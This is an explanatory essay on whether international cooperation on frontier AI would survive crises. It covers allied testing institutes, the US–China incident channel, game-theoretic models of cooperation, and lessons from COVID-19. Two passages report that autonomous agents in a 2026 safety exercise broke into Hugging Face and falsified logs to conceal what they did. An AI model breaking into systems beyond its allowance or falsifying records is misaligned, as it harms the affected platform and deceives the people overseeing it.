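# Whether international cooperation on frontier AI would survive a crisis

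## What the cooperation consists of and what counts as a shock

International cooperation on frontier AI is the work that governments, companies and scientists in different countries do together to understand the most capable AI models and limit their dangers. It is only a few years old. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 commissioned a joint scientific report on AI safety. In 2024 a group of governments founded a network of public bodies that test models. In September 2026 the United States and China, the two main competitors in the field, agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a line for warnings about AI incidents. No pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 has struck since these arrangements began, and no war has broken out between their members. People therefore judge whether the arrangements would survive such a crisis largely by analogy with what happened to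 older kinds of cooperation.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to do many kinds of task. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. A great power is a state whose military, economic and diplomatic strength lets it exert influence across the whole world. Scholars dispute the criteria, but few states qualify in AI. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, puts reported private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected Chinese AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but together the two countries outspend everyone else.

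A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Quartz (2026) lists strengthening armed forces and attacking power grids and financial systems among the possible applications of frontier models, along with non-military effects on employment. A model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities can help a bank fix them or an intelligence service exploit them.

### Three strands

In joint testing, bodies from two or more countries evaluate the same model, or use a shared method, and compare results. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise in which the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led a group of governments in testing AI agents for problems such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information. AI agents are systems that plan a course of action and use tools to carry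 it out.

Incident sharing means telling another country's authorities about a harmful or dangerous AI event. The newest example is the US–China incident channel, which appears in a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times article *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

A safety standard is a written requirement or agreed practice for developing, testing or releasing models, and it may be binding or voluntary. One example is NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance on automated evaluation of language models that the network of public testing bodies issued in July 2026.

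These strands of cooperation require different things from a partner. A government that shares information about an incident has to admit that something went wrong, perhaps at one of its leading companies. Joint testing of a model requires access to it, or at least an exchange of results that may reveal how capable it is. Agreeing on a text about how to run an evaluation reveals much less, although a legally binding standard can cost companies money.

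### Four layers

Cooperation among loosely allied governments runs mainly through AI institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists the members of their network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), as institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Joint testing today depends on these institutes. National interests still matter within the network. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, promised that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

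Rival governments cooperate much less. *Urgent* (2026), from China's official news agency Xinhua, describes the September agreement in nearly the same terms as the White House, as a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The main difference is that Washington says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI". Incident sharing between the two powers depends on this agreement, but joint testing does not. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who expects the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release. That would mean comparing methods, which is much less than examining a model together.

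The dialogue is part of the trade consultation mechanism that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Under this unusual arrangement, the officials fighting a trade war would also have to keep the AI talks going.

Companies form a separate layer of the cooperation because they build the models, and every strand depends on them to some degree. Chatham House notes that most regulators lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models independently, so they rely on what developers report about themselves or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Incident sharing depends on companies directly, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA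 that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

The last layer is scientific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and others, 2026) had more than 100 contributing experts, and the independent experts had full discretion over its content. 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The UN also has a scientific panel, whose first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva (Brookings, 2026). This layer supplies a common account of the risks, but it does not give anyone access to a model or place a duty on any government.

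Safety standards are the hardest strand to place because they draw on several layers at once. Allied institutes write testing guidance together. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though Chatham House calls it non-binding and open to geopolitical pressure. IISD, a Canadian research institute, notes in its summary of the scientists' report that some risk-management practices are starting to become law in a small number of jurisdictions. One shock therefore need not disrupt all three strands. A break between the United States and China would disrupt the incident channel first and might leave the allied testing exercises intact. A quarrel between the United States and Europe, or a developer's decision to withdraw access, would disrupt the testing exercises first and might not affect the incident channel.

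### Where shocks come from

A shock is a sudden event that changes what governments fear, want or can focus on. Slow trends, such as the gradual tightening of export controls on chips, do not count as shocks, though they can create the conditions for one. It is most useful to sort shocks by origin, because the origin affects how a shock changes the reasons for cooperating.

Some shocks begin outside the AI field. A pandemic or a financial crash takes up officials' time and money, and may close borders or cut a testing body's budget, but it does not itself change how dangerous the models are.

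Other shocks begin in the political relationship, such as a war, a round of sanctions, a spy scandal or a change of government. The US–China relationship went through several in 2026. The two presidents agreed on the incident channel in September, nearly seven months into the US–Israeli war in Iran. Trump was then under pressure at home to confront Xi over reports that Beijing had given Tehran intelligence for attacks on US troops, as CNA reports in *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. In November the chief executive of Nvidia, the American maker of AI chips, resigned over an affair with a woman whom US intelligence believes to be a Chinese spy, according to the news analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The administration moved to close loopholes in its chip controls, and a new restriction took effect on the day Trump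 and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of that meeting, which The Straits Times summarises in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, still included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. A pledge is easy to make, and Beijing had its own reasons to keep Trump friendly while the chip dispute worsened. The pledge is better evidence that the two leaders wanted to keep talking than that any technical work was under way.

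The remaining shocks come from AI itself and include accidents, misuse and sudden jumps in capability. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in the summer of 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. That was an accident in the sense that nobody had ordered it. Misuse is when a person or a state deliberately uses a model to cause harm. A capability jump can be a shock without hurting anyone, because it shows officials what is now possible. The debut of Anthropic's model Mythos in spring 2026 had this effect. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the model in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

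These groups overlap. The Nvidia affair was a political shock, but its consequences fell on the AI industry. An accident can also become political within hours. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital is in one country and the model's developer in another, the victims will not know at first whether the attack was deliberate, and their government may respond as if it was.

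### What can happen to an arrangement

After a shock, an arrangement may keep working, survive only on paper, stop and later resume, or end. It persists only if it keeps working throughout the shock. The difference should be visible in whether officials still meet, exchange data and issue warnings.

| Outcome | Meetings | Data | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps working | On schedule, with technical staff in the room | Test results and methods still pass between the parties | A serious incident brings a prompt notice and a reply |
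| Survives only on paper | Rare or ceremonial, with old wording in each communiqué | Little beyond what is already public | The other side learns of incidents from the press |
| Stops and later resumes | A gap with a start and an end that one can date | None during the gap | None during the gap |
| Ends | None, after a withdrawal or a lapsed mandate | None | None, and no office remains to receive them |

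In practice the evidence is often thinner than this. A warning line may be silent because nothing serious has happened, or because something has and nobody called. To know which, an outsider would need a record of test messages, or a publicly known incident for which it later emerged whether one government had told the other. Some understandings are even harder to check. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, however, that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. A later government could drop it without anybody noticing.

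Agreements are especially at risk of surviving only on paper when leaders announce them before their officials have worked out the details. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that, without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, endorsement by leaders yields "a channel rather than a process". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November 2026, public statements had not identified who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The two governments may have settled these matters privately. If they have not, the channel is not yet working, so there is little for a shock to disrupt.

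The earlier US–China talks show how hard it can be to tell whether cooperation has paused or ended. The two governments held an official AI dialogue in Switzerland in May 2024, and that November in Peru they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming administration to continue the dialogue, but that it had not seemed particularly interested. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, counted more than two years without official talks. An observer at the start of 2026 would reasonably have concluded that the talks were finished. By late September, trade negotiators were leading a new dialogue, though it is debatable whether this resumed the old arrangement or replaced it.

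### Four expectations

People have four broad expectations about how crises affect cooperation. One is that shocks leave existing patterns largely unchanged because the balance of power and interests that produced those patterns remains. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued this about pandemics. Another is that shocks break cooperation because frightened governments guard their secrets, blame one another and see a rival's proposals as traps.

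The opposite view is that shocks create cooperation. Chatham House thinks a durable system of AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when the political harm from inaction clearly outweighs the drawbacks of coordination. The remaining view is that well-designed technical channels can survive a shock through insulation, meaning they keep running while the political relationship deteriorates. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in periods of high tension if the two sides find a way to protect sensitive information passing through it.

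## How a shock changes the incentive to cooperate

A government tempted to abandon an agreement in a crisis has to weigh what it would gain by cheating now against what it would lose later. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to compare the two. Its best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

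Suppose two governments have promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Each can cooperate by passing on its warnings, or cheat by keeping its own incidents secret. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in an article that sets out the standard notation (Axelrod (2000)), gives the four possible payoffs these letters:

- T, the temptation, goes to a government that cheats while the other cooperates. It learns from its rival's accidents and reveals none of its own.
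- R, the reward, goes to each government when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each when neither cooperates.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a government that cooperates while the other cheats.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. If the two governments play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S. Both therefore cheat and get P, although both would prefer R.

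Repetition can change this. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. At δ = 0.5, a payoff next round is worth half as much as the same payoff today. Suppose also that each government follows the harshest possible rule, which game theorists call "grim trigger": cooperate until the other side cheats, then never cooperate again. A government that always cooperates can expect

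R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

while a government that cheats today gets T once and P ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperation pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the same threshold in different notation. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Cheating gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every later round, and at δ = 0.5 the discounted later losses also total 2.

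The formula assumes that each government is sure the other will start by cooperating, so it leaves out S, the payoff from being cheated. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also use a stricter test, risk dominance. Cooperation passes this test if it is still the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to cheat from the start. The stricter threshold is (T − R + P − S)/(T − S), which depends on S.

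### What a shock does to the numbers

The table applies both tests to some invented shocks. The payoffs have no units, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | T | R | P | S | Minimum δ | Stricter minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 5 | 3 | 1 | −4 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Cheating becomes more tempting | 9 | 3 | 1 | −4 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mutual failure becomes worse | 5 | 3 | −3 | −4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
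| Both of these at once | 9 | 3 | −3 | −4 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Being cheated becomes worse | 5 | 3 | 1 | −10 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

A jump in capability could raise T if officials concluded that a few months of secret progress would bring a military advantage. An accident could lower P if it convinced them that a model no one could control would hurt both countries. Some events plausibly do both. For example, the debut of the model Mythos may have made a secret lead look more valuable and an uncontrolled race look more dangerous.

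Some crises therefore make cooperation much harder, some make it much easier, and some have effects that cancel out. People who disagree about whether shocks break cooperation or create it may simply have different payoffs in mind.

A shock can also change δ without changing the payoffs. Suppose a government has a δ of 0.7, above the 0.5 it needs to cooperate in normal times. A war scare then convinces it that the relationship has a 30% chance of ending each round for reasons unrelated to cheating. In theory, a random chance that the game ends is equivalent to caring less about the future (Frechette and Yuksel 2016). The government's effective δ is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, just below what cooperation requires. Such fears can be self-fulfilling, because a government that expects an arrangement to collapse has less reason to keep it going.

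Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, counts Axelrod and Robert Keohane among the main contributors to what he calls cooperation theory. These theorists argued that international institutions could help by making contact regular, which lengthens "the shadow of the future", and by providing the information needed to detect cheating. On that view, regularly scheduled meetings do some good even when little happens at them, because they give each side a reason to expect further dealings.

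People behave only partly as the formula predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled laboratory experiments from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. Each subject played several repeated games. By the seventh game, about 49% cooperated in the opening round where δ met the basic threshold, against 14% where it did not. Meeting the stricter threshold raised the figure only to 56%. Cooperation is therefore possible but far from certain when δ meets the threshold. The formula is a better guide to when cooperation will fail. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation fell to low levels below the threshold as players gained experience.

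The gap was much smaller in the first game, at 51% against 34%, before players had gained experience. Washington and Beijing are similarly inexperienced with the incident channel, so their behaviour may follow the payoffs only loosely.

A worse P also helps only up to a point. In the table, S stays below P throughout. If mutual failure (P) became worse than being cheated (S), the game would turn into Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a player who expects the other to stand firm in this game has to give way. The side that can credibly threaten a breakdown can then extract concessions, as de Gaulle did when he threatened to break up the Common Market. A sufficiently frightening AI accident might therefore lead one side to blackmail the other by threatening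 to end cooperation.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similarly mixed result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two companies choosing how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If that risk is low, the companies cannot sustain a joint slowdown. In a middle range, both racing and pacing (keeping in step with safety) are stable. At high risk, pacing is still stable, but unrestrained racing by both companies is not. However, companies that are already far ahead of safety keep racing even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost them too much.

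Fudenberg and Koh study profit-maximising firms, though they think their results might apply to US–China competition. If they do, the effect of an accident would depend on what people learned from it. Learning that unsafe models are more dangerous than they thought would favour restraint, but learning that safety research is much further behind than they thought could make restraint seem too great a sacrifice.

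### The routes by which a shock acts

The payoffs from cooperation cannot be observed directly, so anyone explaining why an arrangement faltered has to look for more concrete causes. A shock can change these payoffs in six main ways, and a single crisis may involve several of them.

**Diverted attention and staff.** A pandemic or financial crash gives the officials who run technical talks more urgent work. Meetings become harder to hold and produce less, even though no government has decided to stop cooperating. Evidence of this would be vacant posts, reassigned staff, and cancelled meetings with friendly countries as well as rivals. Jervis points out that domestic pressures can also help cooperation, because they make an arms race more expensive relative to a government's other goals.

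A crisis that closes borders stops inspectors, engineers and equipment from moving between countries. Officials can still discuss a standard by video, but they may need to travel to test a model at a secure site. If travel is the real obstacle, work that doesn't require it will probably continue, and the rest will probably resume soon after borders reopen.

A leader facing public anger gains by blaming another country, but cooperating with that country then becomes politically harder for him. Speeches that name the other country would be evidence of this, especially if technical staff quietly stay in contact. Trump agreed to the incident channel despite similar pressure over Beijing's reported help for Tehran.

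A government may suspend useful talks to punish the other side for something unrelated, as governments have done with military talks. It will usually name its grievance publicly, since a penalty works only if its target knows the reason, and its talks with other countries should continue. The US–China AI dialogue is vulnerable to this kind of suspension because it is part of the trade consultations, where the two countries have many grievances.

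**Emergency secrecy.** After an attack or during a war, security agencies classify more information and restrict foreigners' access. Partners then receive less, even if everyone still wants to cooperate. The signs would be new classification rules and less detailed test reports. Because such rules tend to apply broadly, allies should notice the change too.

A shock may convince a government, rightly or wrongly, that its rival is more hostile than it had believed. Jervis argues that a government already inclined to see a particular state as an adversary will react faster and more strongly to that state's actions. The government may also assume that its rival knows the government's preparations are defensive, and so read any objection as proof of aggression. In this way, two states that want only security can drive each other into competition. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, following Jervis,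 calls this process the "spiral model".

This last route is the hardest to document while it is happening, because the best evidence is in intelligence assessments and internal memoranda that historians may not see for decades. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, but never considered that neither might, which made the case for building look stronger than it was. Officials in a crisis could make the same mistake about AI, and the public record would show only that their government had decided to press ahead.

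How to restore a dialogue depends on why it stopped. More staff would revive one that lapsed because officials were busy, but would not help if a government had suspended it as a penalty.

### False alarms

So far we have assumed that each government knows for certain whether the other cheated. In reality, it sees only signs of what the other did. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, stresses the importance of being able to tell cooperation from defection. A crisis makes this harder because it produces more unusual events and makes people more likely to see bad faith behind them.

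Suppose a network failure in one country is traced to an AI model in a rival country, and no warning came through the incident channel. Before the failure, the first government thought there was a 5% chance that its rival was hiding incidents. It expects a failure like this, without warning, in 80% of rounds if the rival is hiding incidents and in 10% if the rival is honest, since honest officials sometimes hear about a problem late. By Bayes' rule, the failure raises its estimate that the rival is hiding incidents from 5% to about 30%, so the rival is still probably honest.

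Now suppose a war scare has already raised the starting suspicion to 30%. The same failure pushes it to about 77%, and the rival looks guilty. But the crisis has also swamped the rival's officials, so that late warnings are much more common. If an honest rival would now produce such a failure in 40% of rounds, the correct figure is about 46%. A government that forgets how badly offices work in a crisis will see cheating where there is mostly confusion. (All of these percentages are invented.)

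This kind of mistake is easy to make about AI incidents. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a foreign ministry instead, the ministry's investigators could easily have taken the falsified logs for the work of an intelligence service.

Permanent retaliation works badly when signals can be wrong. If every round carries a 5% chance of a false alarm, an arrangement has only about a 36% chance of lasting twenty rounds, even if nobody cheats. In computer tournaments of the repeated game, the permanent retaliation strategy, known as grim trigger, did poorly, and it did even worse when the organisers added errors to the signals.

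Retaliating for a while and then forgiving limits the damage from a false alarm, but it also deters cheating less. With the normal payoffs in the table, a government that cheats gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in each later round of punishment. One round of retaliation is never enough, because later points count for less. Two rounds work only if δ is at least 0.62, and three rounds need about 0.54, compared with 0.5 for retaliation without end. Governments that care a lot about the future can therefore forgive and still deter cheating. But a crisis tends to lower δ at the same time as false alarms become more common.

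Better information eases the underlying problem. Jervis thinks inspection can relieve immediate worries and give warning of later dangers, though it also exposes secrets. He also recommends dividing one large transaction into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct along the way and loses little if the other cheats. For AI, this might mean exchanging reports on minor incidents for a year or two before relying on the same channel for a major one.

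### When trust matters more than temptation

Some problems are stag hunts rather than prisoner's dilemmas. In the story, which Jervis borrows from Rousseau, the hunters catch a stag if they all hold their positions. If one of them runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. A hunter who trusts the others has no reason to run, but one who fears that another will run may run first.

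Swapping T and R in the normal payoffs turns the game into a stag hunt, with R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −4. Even in a single round, a government then does better by cooperating if it is at least 71% confident that the other will too. A crisis that lowered its confidence from 80% to 70% would end cooperation even if the payoff from cheating stayed the same. If being cheated also became more harmful, so that S fell to −10, the government would need to be about 85% confident.

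Several writers think advanced AI is a problem of this kind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that each state would rather cooperate than win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) turns the race to artificial general intelligence into a stag hunt by raising the assumed value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the ground that cooperation and deterrence would limit the risks. Both arguments are coherent, but they depend on leaders seeing the same danger. A government that believes it could win the race and control the result is still in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever its rival thinks.

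Reassurance can restore cooperation in a stag hunt, so a well-timed phone call from a leader might be enough. The same call would do little in a prisoner's dilemma unless something also made cheating less advantageous.

Jervis thought that fear of being exploited was, in general, the strongest force behind such conflicts. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. Jervis thought the best situation was one where a state could withstand being cheated but would suffer heavily in the long run if cooperation collapsed.

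### Where the model falls short

R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1983, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international cooperation. One difficulty is that nobody can observe the payoffs. Fearon complains that most of the work in such models is arguing over what states' preferences are. Any claim that an AI crisis has raised T (the payoff from defecting while the other side cooperates) more than it has lowered P (the payoff when both defect) has the same problem.

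Fearon's larger objection is that governments have to bargain over an agreement before they can enforce it. There are many ways to write an incident-sharing rule, and each side will prefer some to others. A long shadow of the future helps with enforcement, but it also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live with them for longer. This complicates any attempt to protect cooperation by making it permanent. The incident channel's alert threshold was still unpublished in mid-November 2026, so the two governments may have been bargaining over it. If so, the repeated game described only a later stage. Fearon also notes that when circumstances change, one party to an existing agreement may threaten to stop cooperating unless it gets new terms.

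The model also treats each state as one person with one set of preferences. In an AI crisis, trade negotiators might want to continue the talks while security agencies want to end them, and the president's position might depend on which group had advised him most recently. If a developer also hides an accident from its own government, that government will fail to send a warning without having chosen to cheat, and retaliation will punish officials who knew nothing about the accident.

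## What pandemics did to cooperation between great powers

COVID-19 killed people in every great power within a few months, but this common danger was not enough to make the US and Chinese governments cooperate in 2020. They mostly fought over the origin of the virus, medical supplies and the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, although their scientists cooperated for a while.

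The United States and China had cooperated better in earlier outbreaks. They worked together on SARS in 2003 and on Ebola in West Africa in 2014, according to Axios' *As U.S. and China fight, their scientists collaborate* (2020). But the relationship had deteriorated before COVID-19 appeared. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China by more than two-thirds since the start of 2017. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the damage to cooperation was caused by the pandemic and how much was already there.

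### Drezner's case for continuity

Six months into the pandemic, Drezner (2020), in *The Song Remains the Same*, thought scholars would not come to treat 2020 as a turning point like 1815 or 1945. He calls a change in world politics transformative only if it would have been unlikely had the virus never reached humans. Tracing a chain of events from the disease to an outcome isn't enough, because other causes might have led to the same outcome.

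Drezner illustrates the test with Woodrow Wilson, who caught influenza at the Paris peace conference of 1919. Some historians think the illness led Wilson to accept harsh French terms, and trace the instability of the following decades to it. Drezner replies that Wilson had already shut Senate Republicans out of the negotiations and would have been stubborn with them even in perfect health. The United States would probably have stayed out of the League of Nations anyway, and gentler terms would not have held without the United States.

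A shock can pass this test in two ways. It can suddenly change the distribution of power, the interests of states or the ideas people hold, as great wars have done. Or it can speed up an existing trend until nobody can reverse it. Drezner describes how the second might happen with trade. Export bans and tariffs shrink the firms that depend on foreign markets, so they lose influence over politicians. New firms grow up behind the barriers and lobby to keep them.

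Ancient and early modern epidemics clearly affected the power of states. The plague that struck Athens in 430 BC killed its leader Pericles and, according to Thucydides, destroyed respect for law. The Antonine Plague, which began in 165 AD, ended Roman expansion in Europe. Smallpox and measles helped Spain conquer the Aztecs and Incas, and by one estimate the native population of Mexico and Peru fell by 90% in 120 years. Yellow fever ruined Napoleon's expedition to Haiti, after which he sold Louisiana to the United States.

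The effects of pandemics fade after Napoleon, which Drezner attributes to sanitation, the germ theory of disease, vaccines and antibiotics. Even the influenza of 1918, which killed between 50 and 100 million people, left little trace in the study of international relations. Drezner searched the archive of *International Organization*, the leading journal that published his article, and found no earlier research article that mentioned a pandemic or an epidemic. This is limited evidence that the effects faded, since scholars may have overlooked the subject.

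Drezner expected COVID-19 to follow the modern pattern. The US government had handled the disease badly, but the Federal Reserve was lending dollars to the rest of the world. China had contained the virus early, then lost the goodwill this earned by shipping poor-quality medical goods and threatening its critics. Neither country had gained much relative to the other. Economic interests had also changed little. In March 2020, 80% of the members surveyed by the American Chamber of Commerce in China had no plans to move production out of the country, and Trump was protecting his new trade deal with Beijing.

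He allowed for three exceptions. The pandemic might cause Trump to lose the election, which would matter because Trump was trying to change the international order. It might lead governments to value resilience over efficiency. Or it might be the first of several shocks whose combined effect was greater than any one of them could have alone.

In *The Big Reveal*, McNamara and Newman (2020) rejected both this view and the opposite one, that the virus would remake the world. They thought it had exposed and worsened changes that globalisation had already made. Trade and finance had created networks with choke points, and states had learned to use these against each other. In March 2020 a German newspaper reported that the Trump administration had offered a large sum to a German company developing a vaccine. The US government denied it, but the German government took the threat seriously enough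 to buy a €300 million stake in the company. Governments had also come to depend on private firms. When they wanted apps to trace infections, they could use only the technical options that large technology companies gave them.

The two sides agree that the important trends began before the virus, but differ on what to measure. Drezner looks at the power and interests of states, which can stay the same while control over a vital network changes hands. McNamara and Newman would notice that change, but their argument is harder to test because almost any later event can count as a trend the pandemic revealed.

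### The forecast six years later

Drezner wrote that predictions of a COVID-19 death toll in the millions had not come true, but the WHO later estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. In a way, his error strengthens his argument, because a far deadlier pandemic than he expected still left the United States and China as the two leading powers.

World politics has changed a good deal since 2020, but scholars mostly attribute this to causes other than the pandemic. *The Future of Global Governance and World Order* (Leeds, Mosley and colleagues, 2025), which introduces fifteen essays on the subject, does not list the pandemic among the causes. The long-term causes it lists include the rise of China, populism, the backlash against globalisation, new technology and climate change, and it adds the disruption of Trump's second term.

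The first of Drezner's exceptions may have come true for a while. Leonardo Baccini, Abel Brodeur and Stephen Weymouth estimated in 2021 that Trump would probably have won re-election with 5% fewer COVID-19 cases. If they are right, the pandemic gave the United States four years under Joe Biden, who favoured international organisations. Much of that effect disappeared after voters elected Trump again in 2024.

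The second exception also has some support. Shortages during the pandemic strengthened the case for making computer chips in the United States, and Congress voted large subsidies for this in 2022. But the American restrictions on chip exports to China that began the same year grew out of fears about Chinese military power, and Washington would very likely have imposed them without any pandemic.

Public hostility is harder to attribute to the pandemic. Pew found that 66% of Americans had an unfavourable view of China in March 2020 and 83% in 2023. Drezner had cited early polls to argue that the disease was not making Americans more hostile, which looks too confident given the later figures. But Beijing's crackdown in Hong Kong and its support for Russia during the war in Ukraine came in the same years and could also have contributed to the rise.

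### Masks and vaccines

Governments put their own citizens first. By early May 2020 they had imposed 157 export controls on medical supplies and medicines across 86 jurisdictions, according to figures Drezner cites. China kept its masks and other protective equipment at home in early 2020, and the United States soon did the same.

Governments held back medical supplies mainly because of urgent need at home, not rivalry. Germany and France, close allies in a single market, both restricted exports of protective equipment in March 2020, while Italy was pleading for help. Hospitals needed masks immediately, so governments gained at once from breaking a promise to share them, and any loss of trust came later. Many governments lifted the controls once supplies recovered.

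Vaccines were scarce for longer. A group of international health bodies set up COVAX to buy doses jointly and distribute them fairly. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but reached one billion only in January 2022 and nearly two billion by the end of 2023. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply in advance. India, whose factories COVAX relied on, then held back exports in the spring of 2021 as its own epidemic surged. COVAX still survived and kept delivering vaccines.

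China joined COVAX in October 2020, while the United States stayed out until Joe Biden took office. Outside the scheme, the two powers competed for influence. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had run a secret social media campaign to make Filipinos distrust Chinese vaccines when few others were available to them. Because the vaccines came from its rival, the United States went well beyond failing to cooperate and worked to stop third countries from accepting protection against a shared danger.

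### What scientists did

Researchers at first cooperated more, while their governments cooperated less. *Consolidation in a crisis* (Fry, Cai and colleagues, 2020) compared 6,105 coronavirus papers from 2018 and 2019 with 4,327 from the first sixteen weeks of 2020. Papers with authors in both the United States and China rose from 3.6% of the total to 4.9%. That is roughly 220 joint papers in two years, then about 210 in less than four months.

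Over the same period, the share of papers by authors from more than one country fell from 42% to 31%. Fry and colleagues had expected a fall because scientists in an emergency don't have time to find and coordinate with new partners, so they turn to people they already know. Some of the drop occurs because only the later sample includes preprints (papers that have not yet passed peer review). Without preprints, the later figure is 35%.

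Lee and Haupt (2021), in *Scientific Collaboration on COVID-19 Amidst Geopolitical Tensions between the US and China*, also found that the two countries collaborated at a higher rate on COVID-19 than they had in the previous five years or did on other subjects in 2020.

*One-year in* (Wagner, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reports that China's output of COVID-19 papers and its part in international work fell rapidly during 2020, while the United States and Britain became the most frequent partners. One explanation is political pressure. *Scientific collaboration formation* (Haupt and Lee, 2023) mentions closer Chinese government control over research on the virus, and fear among American scientists, especially those of Chinese descent, of a US Justice Department campaign against Chinese espionage. A simpler explanation is that countries published more when they had more infections, and China had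 few after the spring of 2020, according to *International Collaboration During the COVID-19 Crisis* (Cai, Fry and Wagner, 2021).

Haupt and Lee interviewed 50 and surveyed 91 US-based scientists who had published on COVID-19 with colleagues in China. Trust from earlier work together had encouraged these scientists to collaborate. The sample includes only people who had published a joint paper, so it can't show how many similar relationships broke down during the pandemic.

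The wider decline began before the pandemic. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds that American and Chinese scientists have become less inclined to work together since 2015. This is a measure of preference, and the number of joint papers kept growing for some years because both countries were publishing more. Haupt and Lee report 62,904 joint papers in 2020, up from 2,128 in 1996. Science as a whole became more international, with international teams producing nearly 23% of the world's papers in 2022, up from 16% in 2003, according to Axios' *The global web of science collaboration is expanding* (2023).

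AI research collaboration between China and the United States in particular appears to have slowed. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in international collaboration on machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to fewer papers co-written by Chinese and American authors. It also cites Stanford's count of the two countries' joint AI papers, which roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021.

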